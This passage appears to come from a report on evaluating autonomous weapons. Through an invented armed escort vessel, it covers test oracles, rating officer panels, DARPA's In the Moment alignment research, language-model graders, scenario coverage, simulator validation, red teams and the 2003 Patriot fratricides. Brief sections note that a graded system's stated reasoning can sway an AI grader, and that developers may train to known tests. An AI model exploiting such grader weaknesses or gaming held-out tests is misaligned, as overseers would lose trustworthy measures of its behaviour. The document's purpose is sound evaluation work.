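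The group also argues that these weapons can't read the subtle cues that reveal people's intentions. A benchmark could test that claim by staging surrenders or having fishermen behave oddly out of fear. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reports the American position at the UN this year that human judgement in war is "often flawed". A benchmark could test that too, but it would have to run human crews through the same scenarios, and none of the three metrics includes that comparison. The same article quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who calls it "morally repugnant" for robots to take human lives. His objection would stand even if the machines made fewer mistakes, so no score could settle it.

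*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that benchmarks for military AI can reveal a system's tendencies before deployment, but can't settle who is morally responsible or whether an action is lawful, and can't fully predict behaviour in the field. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who also applied for the ASIMOV contract, fears that soldiers will excuse a killing by saying that the computer told them to do it. A readiness level could give their superiors a similar excuse. If the escort fires at a ferry in a crowded strait, its commander might cite its readiness level as the reason for sending it there, even though the test for that level may never have included a ferry.

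## Who judges an action when experts disagree on the right answer

Readiness levels, pass rates and counts of wrongful engagements all depend on a test oracle, which is a means of sorting right actions from wrong ones. For a navigation program, the oracle can be a surveyed position, and testers check whether the program's answer falls within ten metres of it. Many of the invented escort's decisions have no such reference. Testers can record everything the escort does but have no dependable way to tell whether it did the right thing, which software engineers call the test oracle problem.

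Going through the recordings takes labour, but the harder problem is that competent people can watch the same recording and disagree. DARPA (2022) announced a research programme called In the Moment that deals with decisions on which such people disagree. Its manager, Matt Turek, said conventional ways of evaluating AI don't work for these decisions because they require "human agreement to create ground-truth data", a set of answers that everyone accepts as correct.

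The judge also needs to see more than the result. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and argues that mission results alone can't show which of these went wrong. For instance, an escort that passes a fishing boat without firing may not have detected it. The judge therefore needs the data from the escort's test ports as well as its track.

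The candidates for the job are a written rule, the commander who gave the order, a panel of officers and an automated grader.

### A written rule

A fixed rule takes the least effort to apply and is the most consistent way to judge, because the same standard applies to the thousandth run as to the first. It works when someone can write down the right answer before the trial and instruments can measure the facts. The escort's area and recall criteria meet both conditions. So does the limit on wrongful engagements, at least in a trial.

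Rules fail without warning in cases their writers didn't foresee. For example, one rule requires the escort to hold fire when an attacker is moving away from the convoy and is within 100 metres of a fishing boat. If the "fishing boat" is an abandoned hull, a shot still counts as a failure under the rule, even though no civilians were at risk. The test plan can allow a third verdict, "outside the rule", that sends such cases to a person, but it must define in advance which cases qualify.

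### The commander who gave the order

The commander is the natural judge of intent, because nobody else can say with the same authority what an order meant. But subordinates often misjudge what their commander wants, and commanders don't always notice.

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, studied how commanders communicate intent and wrote a chapter on the subject with David Woods, *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000). In one experiment, four battalion commanders received the same kind of brigade order, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They had a week to write their orders, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander.

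An investigator used these orders to write two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could no longer carry out their assigned task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the second, they had finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders stated what they expected each company to do, then compared this with what the company commanders decided.

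The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) matched their intent. But in three of those, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate seemed to be thinking in the right direction. Without these six, 11 of the 32 matched (34%).

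The sample is small. Even if the 32 decisions were independent, a result of 53% would be compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 69%, and decisions by the same officer about the same order are not independent. A mismatch is also not always a bad decision, since a company commander may have had a better idea than his superior. The results are more than 25 years old. Still, they are a good reason not to compare the escort with an imaginary lieutenant who always understands the order. The officers had worked together for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served together longer showed no clear advantage.

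The company commanders who succeeded referred to the intent statement and planned to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who failed generally didn't refer to it, and some kept to their assigned task after events had made it pointless. In some cases, the two officers interpreted a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently.

The escort's testers could follow the same order as this experiment. Before each run, the commander writes down which actions would be acceptable and which would not, and the tester keeps the sheet sealed until the run is over. Otherwise, a commander who has waited two years for the vessel may decide that whatever it did was roughly what the order meant. A second officer should compare the sheet with the log, since the battalion commanders were too generous in three cases out of 17. Shattuck also proposed a training exercise in which commander and subordinates reason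 aloud on video about the same reports and compare their reasoning. The escort's commander could also be recorded reasoning aloud, because spoken reasons often cover cases that the sheet leaves out.

A commander can judge a few dozen cases this way but not several thousand. The verdicts also reflect one person's judgment, so when a new commander takes over, the escort may no longer do what its commander wants, even though its software is unchanged.

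### A panel of officers

A panel of officers can share the work of judging an action, and their verdicts show where professional opinion divides. A panel suits decisions that the order leaves open, such as whether an autonomous escort left its station too early. The officers should record their verdicts separately before discussing them, because junior members may otherwise follow the senior one. They should see what the escort's sensors had detected at the time but not how the encounter ended, because a decision to fire on a boat looks much worse once they know it belonged to a fisherman.

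If testers run human crews through the same encounters as a baseline, they should mix the crews' recordings with the escort's without telling the panel which are which. This stops the panel from holding machines to a different standard.

In a US Air Force experiment, people and six AI systems worked on the same planning problems, which included organising air strikes, diverting aircraft to another base and protecting a damaged warship. Both had the same 20-page brief, with the commander's intent and tables of data on missiles and electronic warfare systems. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "acceptable". The AI systems were 97% faster, and 90% of their plans were acceptable.

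These figures come from diena.lt, a Lithuanian news site that relied on reports by Defense Express and Breaking Defense. It doesn't identify the judges or explain what they meant by "acceptable". They may have meant that experienced officers would have signed nine in ten of the AI plans, or only that nine in ten broke none of the limits in the tables. The
second standard is much lower and favours a machine that can retain every figure in the brief.

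The human baseline was also weak. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible for the experiment, told Breaking Defense that its designers had deliberately put people under heavy stress and tight deadlines. Some participants worked outside their own field, and the youngest had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The 48% therefore reflects hurried people doing partly unfamiliar work. Those conditions may be realistic for some wartime staffs, but a buyer replacing an experienced crew needs a baseline from a similarly experienced one. The six AI systems also weren't ready for full deployment.

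### Measuring the judges

Before relying on a panel, the tester should measure how often its members agree. In a hypothetical trial, two officers separately review 100 of the escort's actions. Each accepts 70, and they give the same verdict on 80.

| | Second officer accepts | Second officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First officer accepts | 60 | 10 |
| First officer rejects | 10 | 20 |

Agreement on 80% sounds good, but some of it would occur by chance. If each officer accepted 70% of the actions at random, they would both accept 49% and both reject 9%, and so agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

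> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two officers' kappa of 0.52 is about halfway between, which a common rule of thumb calls "moderate". The table is more informative than that label. Of the 40 actions that at least one officer rejected, both rejected only 20.

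Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If two officers each accept 99 actions of 100 and reject different ones, they agree on 98%, but kappa is slightly below zero. Most of the escort's encounters will be uneventful, so a panel that reviewed a random sample of them could agree almost perfectly without showing that its members can recognise the same bad action. To measure the panel, the tester should add staged cases in which the escort does something doubtful or plainly wrong.

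### Setting a pass mark

In the table, both officers accept 60 of the escort's actions, each officer accepts 70, and at least one accepts 80. If the pass mark is 75, the escort passes only if an action counts when either officer accepts it. The test plan must therefore specify how to combine the officers' verdicts as well as how many accepted actions the escort needs.

Disagreement also limits the score that any system could achieve. Suppose the two officers consider 100 staged cases before the trial, choose between firing and waiting in each, and differ on 20. The escort can match only one of them in each of those 20 cases, so its average match with the two officers can't exceed 90%. A pass mark of 95% would reject every vessel and any human officer scored the same way.

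It makes more sense to score the 80 agreed cases separately, and the pass mark for them can be high, such as 95%. In the other 20 cases, the escort could pass by doing anything that the rules of engagement allow and at least one officer accepts, or by asking the operator when there is time. Leaving these cases out would make the escort look better than it is, because they are probably the hardest. The tester must use the officers' advance answers to decide which cases count as disputed. If the officers disagree on more than a fifth of the cases (again an invented figure), the order is probably too vague, and the tester should take it back to the commander.

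The buyer could also pass the vessel only if the panel accepts its actions at least as often as those of human crews in the mixed recordings. A harsh panel would then affect the result less, because it would judge both harshly. But a weak crew makes the test easy to pass, as the Air Force experiment shows.

None of this should loosen the limit of 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian boats. The testers know which boats are civilian, so a shot at one of them counts against the limit however the panel votes. The panel can help explain the shot, for instance by reporting that most officers would have made the same mistake with the same sensor picture. The buyer may then decide to improve the sensors.

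### Matching one person's judgement

Better briefings can remove some disagreements, such as those over the meaning of "delay". Others remain because the officers weigh the same risks differently. In the Moment begins with the second kind. Its researchers measure how closely a system's decisions resemble those of a particular person, rather than whether the decisions are right. They call this resemblance alignment, and they test whether it makes people more willing to delegate to the system.

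Researchers on this question have mainly studied medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes each medic's style by a set of attributes drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Each scenario in its dataset offers choices that express a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues used four attributes: how much medics favour patients who weren't to blame for the incident, how much they favour their own unit, how far they put their own safety first, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

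Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measure such attributes by giving participants psychological tests and then a series of difficult triage choices. The researchers turn the choices into a probability distribution, which shows how strongly a person tends to express an attribute and how much this varies. They estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 choices per person per scenario, but they used fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing, so the profiles are approximate.

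They then compare the person's distribution with the system's, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. In a simplified form, p is the share of cases in which the person makes a given choice, q is the system's share, and m is the average of the two:

> divergence = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m)

The sums run over all the choices. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the escort's commander would hold fire in 80% of a set of difficult cases. A vessel that holds fire in 60% has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that holds fire in 20% has about 0.28. But a vessel that holds fire in 80% of cases has a divergence of 0 even if it fires in some where the commander would have waited, so an acceptance test would also have to compare the decisions case by case.

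DARPA planned a comparison to find out whether alignment matters to users. According to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned algorithm, an ordinary one and a human, without knowing which was which, and choose whom they would delegate to. McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them from a group made up largely of combat medics. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an ordinary one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. That equals the target for the programme's second phase, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives as an increase from 60% to 85%.

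The medics had to choose one of the two systems, however, so the 85% shows which one they preferred, not whether they would have delegated to either. The link between alignment and trust ratings was much weaker. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

An earlier pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training found a similarly weak link between alignment and trust. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) scored alignment as 1 if the system and the participant made the same choice and 0 if they made opposite choices. A matching choice raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%, but the correlations were only 0.15 in one group and 0.22 in the other. They also suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the system, although that combination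 had no significant effect in their statistical test.

The British trial used the same methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes tests that Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, ran in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Participants first revealed their priorities in desktop scenarios and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. The lead medic was an AI that either shared their priorities or didn't, but participants learned that it was an AI only after the exercise. This kept prejudice against machines out of their answers, but it also meant the trial didn't measure whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Dstl published no results with the description and said only that the findings would inform its research on human-AI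 teams.

People's willingness to delegate decisions to a system shows how much they trust it, but an acceptance test has to establish whether the system is trustworthy. People in these studies favour systems that decide as they do, which is reassuring only if they decide well. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that faithfully copied a medic who puts his own unit first could break the law.

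Cohn and colleagues expect their methods to also apply to rules of engagement, but the published results come from triage. For the escort, alignment would be most useful within limits the commander can't change. The confidence required before the escort fires at a boat, for example, shouldn't depend on who is in command. But two commanders might lawfully differ about how early the escort should leave its station to meet a possible threat, and the vessel could have a setting for that. Its tester would then have to try the setting's whole range, because the next commander may choose the other end.

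### An automated grader

Thousands of simulated runs produce more records than officers can read, so testers will want a language model to mark them. Kitware has used a model for a related task in the In the Moment program. The model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target person's. If the target for protecting bystanders is 0.8, and the model rates firing at 0.1, blocking the attacker at 0.7 and withdrawing at 1.0, the arithmetic picks blocking. This method leaves a record of the ratings that a person can check.

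Kitware reports that its system matched people better than ordinary models did and earned higher trust ratings. This is a contractor's account of its own work. Because it concerns choosing an action, it doesn't show how accurately a model can judge another system's actions.

Grading a whole run is harder. In their 2026 review of testing methods, Richard and colleagues cite recent studies in which grading by final outcome missed unsafe actions, invalid commands and inefficient plans during the run. They also found that measures of whether a system kept to its goal are at an early stage and not standardised. A model can easily score whether a system followed the commander's intent, but without an established measure, the tester has to show how accurate that score is.

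The records may be incomplete. In one scenario in the review, a maritime surveillance system chooses which sources to consult based on the gaps it finds in its own picture, so the completeness of that picture depends partly on the system under test. Similarly, a grader that read only the escort's log would miss any fishing boat the escort never detected, so it needs tracks from an independent radar. The reasoning that the system under test gives for its actions can also sway a language model's verdict.

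Before using a grader, the tester should try it on cases where the officers agreed, and count wrong passes and wrong failures separately. If 90 of 100 such actions are acceptable and 10 are not, a grader that passes five of the bad actions and fails five of the good ones agrees with the officers 90% of the time. That is more often than the two officers in the earlier example agreed with each other, but the grader misses half of the bad actions, and its kappa is only about 0.44.

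Having three copies of one language model vote on each case may not help, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A grader built on the same model as the escort's planner is a particularly poor choice, because if the planner treats driving through fishing nets as acceptable, the grader may too.

If officers use a grader with these error rates to pick out cases for review, they should also check a random sample of the cases it accepts. Without the sample, they would review 10 cases, find five bad actions and miss the other five. A random 20 of the 90 accepted cases would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the five missed actions. Any change to the model or its instructions makes it a different grader, so the tester has to repeat the check. The buyer should also keep a fixed copy of the model, because a supplier that hosts it can update it during a trial.

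## Choosing scenarios, simulations and live trials

Panels and graders can judge only what the escort does in the trial, and a calm sea with two predictable fishing boats shows them little. The tester therefore chooses scenarios in five steps: declare the operating envelope; list the factors that could change the vessel's behaviour; pick combinations of those factors; assign each combination to simulation, a laboratory bench or the sea; and withhold some combinations from the developer.

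### The operating envelope

For the invented escort, the envelope might be one named strait, by day or night, with visibility of at least two kilometres, waves of up to two metres, no more than 20 other boats within 500 metres, and up to four attacking boats at a time. The crew must be able to check each limit at sea, so "normal fishing traffic" would be too vague without a definition of normal.

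Testers could learn a lot about older weapons by testing them at the limits of their operating conditions. An aircraft's performance changes smoothly inside its limits, with exceptions that testers can predict from physics, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, explains why this approach is risky with machine learning. A learned model can react sharply to a tiny change in its input, so it may fail anywhere inside those limits, and no theory predicts where. The escort could do well in a flat calm and in two-metre waves but still fail in one-metre waves when the sun is low.

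### From 6,561 combinations to 45

Testers can find factors by asking sailors and fishermen what confuses them and by looking for conditions that were scarce in the developer's training data. The list below is invented, and a real one would be longer.

| Factor | Three levels | Where testers can best reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | At sea |
| Waves | Calm, moderate, rough | At sea |
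| Boat type | Skiff, trawler, ferry | At sea |
| Other boats within 500 m | None, 5, 20 | Simulation |
| Boat's movement | Steady, drifting, fast approach | Simulation |
| Boat's identity signal | Correct, missing, false | Bench |
| Jamming | None, satellite navigation, navigation and radio | Bench |
| Orders | Unchanged, marked area moved, recall | Simulation with a real operator |

Eight factors at three levels each give 3^8, or 6,561, combinations. Running each combination once at sea would take almost two years at ten encounters a day.

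Fortunately, many faults need only one or two conditions to appear. A camera may fail on trawlers at dusk whatever the waves are doing. A design that includes every pair of levels at least once will stage that situation, and it needs far fewer runs because each run covers many pairs at the same time. Nine runs are enough for the first four factors:

| Run | Light | Waves | Boat type | Other boats |
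|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Skiff | None |
| 2 | Day | Moderate | Trawler | 5 |
| 3 | Day | Rough | Ferry | 20 |
| 4 | Dusk | Calm | Trawler | 20 |
| 5 | Dusk | Moderate | Ferry | None |
| 6 | Dusk | Rough | Skiff | 5 |
| 7 | Night | Calm | Ferry | 5 |
| 8 | Night | Moderate | Skiff | 20 |
| 9 | Night | Rough | Trawler | None |

For any two columns, every pairing of their levels appears in exactly one row. All eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 9 pairings of levels, so the runs must cover 252 pairings. Each run covers 28 of them. Some pairings inevitably repeat across runs, but about 15 runs are enough. Covering every combination of levels for any three factors takes about 45 runs, because there are 1,512 such combinations. Adding a ninth factor, such as whether the marked area has a bend in it, would triple the full set to 19,683, but about 15 runs would still cover every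 pair.

The nine-run table can miss failures that depend on three conditions at once. It has a skiff at night, a skiff in rough water and rough water at night, but no skiff in rough water at night. Suppose the escort's radar loses small boats among big waves, and its camera can find them again except in the dark. The vessel would pass all nine runs but fail to detect a skiff in rough water at night. With eight factors, 15 runs can cover at most 56% of the combinations of three levels. The 45-run design covers all of those, but at most 56% of the combinations of four levels.

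These designs have other weaknesses that more runs of the same kind won't fix:

- A fault that appears in one run out of ten under the same conditions will usually escape a design that tries those conditions once.
- Nothing in the design covers a factor that nobody listed, such as fishing nets.
- Testers try three levels of each factor and have to assume that the vessel behaves sensibly between them.

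Design of experiments, the standard statistical method for choosing a few test conditions and estimating results between them, assumes that a system's behaviour changes smoothly as conditions change. The Department of Defense concludes that this method tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are, and that covering designs may not be sufficient either. It recommends using the standard methods for average performance and a separate search for the worst cases, in which testers use each result to choose the next test. It also expects test points to be denser and more widely spread than usual.

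For the escort, the search might begin with a run in which the vessel nearly fired at a trawler. Software then changes the trawler's heading by a few degrees, keeps whichever version brought the escort closer to firing, and repeats. This method is good at finding failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur. If 10,000 such runs produce 30 wrongful engagements, the rate isn't 3 in 1,000, because the software kept choosing scenarios that brought the escort closer to firing.

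The tester can't estimate that rate from the 45-run design either, because a third of its runs involve a ferry, while ferries may be one boat in 200 in the strait. To check the limit of 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian boats, the tester needs a separate and much larger set of encounters with the mix of boats the convoy will meet.

### Simulation, bench and sea

Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts the vessel's real computers and receivers on a bench and feeds them simulated signals. It comes between digital simulation and a live trial. The Department of Defense expects programmes to integrate an AI model roughly in this order: digital simulation, the bench, prototype hardware, and near-production equipment. Each stage is more realistic than the one before and takes longer to prepare.

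The invented buyer could simulate all 60 combinations from the 15-run and 45-run designs. Testers would run each combination 100 times with fishermen aboard the approaching boat and 100 times with attackers, for 12,000 runs. On the bench, they would run the 15 combinations that cover every pair, ten times with each crew, for 300 runs. They would run the same 15 at sea once with each crew, for 30 live encounters, with the weapon locked and a recorder noting when it would have fired. They could then compare each live encounter with simulations of the same combination and crew.

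Some combinations are too dangerous to stage with people, such as 20 fishing boats packed together on a rough night. Remotely controlled boats can replace some of the crewed ones. Where they can't, the test report should list the combination as tried only in simulation, so that the commander doesn't assume it was tested live.

The guidebook's advice on simulation is hard to apply because the automated tools that search for worst cases all need an approved simulator, yet the department reports that simulations are "not yet ready" for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. A failure in a crude simulator is still worth investigating because it may be real, but a pass is weak evidence until someone has checked the simulator. Live runs should also start early, since they can expose basic faults, like the wrong turn that the War on the Rocks test pilot had to correct on the first live flight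 of a new autonomy package.

### Keeping scenarios from the developer

Developers who know the test will prepare for it. Machine learning developers usually guard against this by setting aside part of the data, typically 10 to 30%, and never training on it. The Department of Defense describes splitting this portion again, into a set for the developer's own tests and one or more sets for outside testers. The same precaution works for scenarios. The escort's developer needs to know the envelope and the eight factors, but not which 12 of the 60 combinations the buyer is holding back or which local fishing boats will appear in them.

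The tester should draw the 12 at random. Otherwise they may be harder than the rest, which could also explain a lower score. If the vessel acts correctly in 97% of runs on the 48 shared combinations and 82% on the others, it has probably learned to handle those 48 in particular. The held-back set must also resemble the strait without duplicating the training data. The department points out that a test set too similar to that data reveals little about new conditions, while the system will fail on one too different and testers will learn little from the failure. Researchers are still working on how to measure the right distance. Once the developer has seen the results, the 12 are no longer secret. A scene generator such as the one Saab is building for ASIMOV could replace them cheaply, provided the developer doesn't train on its output.

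In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a shared testing system, or "evaluation harness", under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness would put any vendor's AI through the same government tests. It would include an interface to the model, an engine that runs the tests, a scoring system, reports and continuous monitoring. It should also reproduce failing networks in a controlled way and attack the AI automatically. Bidders for the accompanying benchmarks had to explain how they would prevent gaming. The defence correspondent Michael Peck adds that the system had to avoid favouring any vendor or type of software, and that it should show whether people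 and AI together do better than either alone.

Companies had 13 days to respond, until 24 March. No award or finished harness had been made public by early December. If a harness exists, it could help test some of the escort's factors, such as a lost radio link or a changed order, and help with the comparison against a human crew. But the request for "adversarial prompts" suggests a focus mainly on language models, and someone would still have to supply the waves, trawlers and fishermen.

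### Checking the simulator against the sea

To validate the simulator, the tester records what it predicts for each live encounter before the boats go out. The tester should compare not only the final decisions but also what the sensors received, when the escort recognised the boat and how long it took to react, because two errors can cancel in the final decision. For example, a simulated camera that is too sharp and simulated spray that is too heavy might together give the right answer by day and the wrong one at night. The Department of Defense's checklist includes similar questions about whether the simulator has realistic sensor inputs, accurate timing and the randomness of the real environment, and whether anyone has compared its predictions with live data using suitable statistics.

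Suppose the simulator predicts that the escort will recognise a trawler at 1,800 metres by day and 1,200 metres at dusk, but at sea the distances are 1,750 and 700 metres. The daytime prediction is good, but the recordings show that the dusk prediction is wrong because salt dries on the real lens and scatters the low light. The programmers add salt to the simulated lens until the simulator also predicts 700 metres. This isn't evidence that the simulator is now right, since they adjusted it to produce that result. The tester has to check it against other dusk encounters that the programmers haven't seen.

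A simulator whose results usually match those at sea may still be wrong about the encounters that matter. In a hypothetical case, 10 of every 1,000 civilian boats are drifting without lights, and the escort never fires at the other 990, in simulation or at sea. It fires at 2% of the drifting boats in simulation but would fire at 40% of them at sea, because the simulator shows unlit hulls more clearly than the escort's camera does.

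> Simulated rate: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 wrongful engagements per 1,000 civilian boats
>
> Real rate: 10 × 0.40 = 4 per 1,000

The vessel stays well within the limit in simulation, but at sea it wrongfully engages 0.4% of ordinary civilian boats, four times the limit. A live trial with 100 such boats would still have about a 67% chance (0.996^100) of producing no wrongful engagements, and the tester would then truthfully report that the live results agreed with the simulation.

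Ten live encounters with drifting, unlit boats would almost certainly have exposed the error, since the escort had only about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of sparing all ten. A tester with few days at sea should therefore use many of them to test conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, and fewer to confirm that it handles easy cases such as a trawler at noon. This works only for unusual conditions that someone has thought of, and the simulator's developers may have overlooked the same ones as the people who trained the vessel.

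### Opponents who adapt

None of the eight factors changes in response to what the escort does, but attackers will adapt. Directive 3000.09 requires testing against adaptive adversaries, and the simplest way to provide them is to hire a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. The team gets boats, a modest budget and the results of each round before planning the next. The Department of Defense similarly advises programmes to pay for "free-play testing", in which participants don't follow a script.

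In a hypothetical test with a pass mark of 18, the escort stops 19 of 20 attackers in the first round, then 18, 15 and 13 in later rounds. Unless the test plan specifies which round counts, the programme office will prefer the first. The last is the better choice, because real attackers in the strait would learn too. But a good red team will defeat any system if it has unlimited time, so the plan should fix the number of rounds and keep the red team's budget close to what real attackers could afford.

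Testers can try cheap decoys. A buoy with a metal reflector looks like a boat on radar, and a fast uncrewed boat can repeatedly charge at the convoy and turn away until the escort has left its station or used up its ammunition. Testers should record whether the escort fires and how long each decoy keeps it away from the ships.

Using civilians as cover is harder to deal with because the red team can exploit the escort's restraint. Under the criteria in the test plan, the escort holds fire or asks the operator whenever an attacker is within 100 metres of a fishing boat. Attackers who work this out will creep from one fishing boat to the next until they are close to a freighter. Changing the 100-metre limit can't remove the problem, because a smaller distance puts fishermen at more risk and a larger one gives attackers more shelter. The tester should run the attack, measure how close the attackers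 get, and report the result to the commander.

A crew might also raise its hands, wait for the escort to come alongside, and then open fire. Faking a surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but some crews will still do it. The red team should stage both false and real surrenders in an order the developer can't predict. If every surrender in the trial were false, a vessel that fired at people with their hands up would score best. The commander might decide that the escort should stop attacking, keep its distance, call the operator, and fire again only if the boat resumes its attack. A tester can score each of those steps for both real and false surrenders.

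### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, had been through two decades of development and testing when it shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq as it began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, and the crew fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had followed its rules of engagement for self-defence.

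The inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was based on types from around the world and was so broad that an ordinary descent matched it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The planners of the return route hadn't accounted for the batteries' locations. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army trained crews to engage early and trust the system.

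According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the system's designers and testers had treated its operators, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

In the second incident, Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and a third flier died. American units fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft during the campaign, so 18% of their engagements were wrongful. Per coalition flight, of which there were about 41,000, the rate was roughly 1 in 20,000. A tester who saw only the second figure might have thought the system very safe.

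The tests had already revealed part of the problem. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot would have shot down friendly planes in trials with real aircraft and soldiers if the missiles had been live. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, noted that the encrypted identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Better scenarios alone wouldn't have prevented the deaths, since some of the existing ones had already exposed the danger.

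The Army had assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked this. The operators were poorly prepared to catch them. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

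Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the Defense Science Board calculated about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged. Probably no pre-war test had combined a silent aircraft, missing codes, an isolated battery and a sky full of friendly traffic, but this is an inference, because the board's full report is classified and none of these public accounts lists the test conditions. Even a test design that covered every combination of three conditions wouldn't have guaranteed a test with all four.

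Some of the failures recurred after the war, when the Army tested new software in 2006 that was meant to correct them. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of that test, found that similar shootings of friendly aircraft were "all-too-frequent" in the results. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance. Hawley had a professional interest in having human factors taken seriously, but the Defense Science Board had also called for more operator control and changes to training.

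The Patriot case is a reason to test the invented escort with a friendly patrol boat that has a dead transponder and approaches at speed while the operator has no data link. It is also a reason to run long, dull watches in which almost every boat is harmless. The operators should be sailors with ordinary training, not the manufacturer's best team. During those watches, the tester makes the vessel announce that it is about to fire on a friendly or civilian boat, and records how often the operator stops it. If the sailors stop only 4 of 10 such shots, the buyer can't rely on them to catch the vessel's mistakes.

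## How many trials a claim needs

Once the tester has chosen the encounters, the number of runs depends on how sure the buyer wants to be and how many failures the test plan allows, which is zero in the simplest plan.

### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose the invented escort wrongly engages a share p of the civilian boats it meets, and the result of one encounter has no effect on the next. It gets through one encounter without a wrongful engagement with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. The buyer wants a vessel at the limit to pass no more than 5% of the time:

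> (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the escort must complete 2,995 encounters with civilian boats without a wrongful engagement. For small failure rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses this rule to set how far a car must drive without a hazardous event, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

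Rearranging the formula gives the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, here 95%. After n trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Sixty live trials without a failure therefore give a bound of about 4.9%, nearly 50 times the limit. They would still be enough for several of the escort's other criteria. Showing that the escort does the right thing at least 95% of the time takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing at least 90% takes 29.

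At 95% confidence, a vessel just over the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a passing vessel is good also depends on how many bad ones suppliers submit, so it can be well below 95%. Suppose a buyer tests 100 designs, of which 90 are just over the limit and 10 are ten times better than the limit. On average, about 4.5 of the bad designs and 7.4 of the good ones pass, so more than a third of the designs that pass are bad.

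### What the buyer and the supplier risk

The test above caps the buyer's risk (accepting a vessel that is over the limit) at 5%, but it does not control the supplier's risk (a good vessel failing by bad luck). A vessel that wrongly engages 1 boat in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still fails about 26% of the time (1 − 0.9999^2,995).

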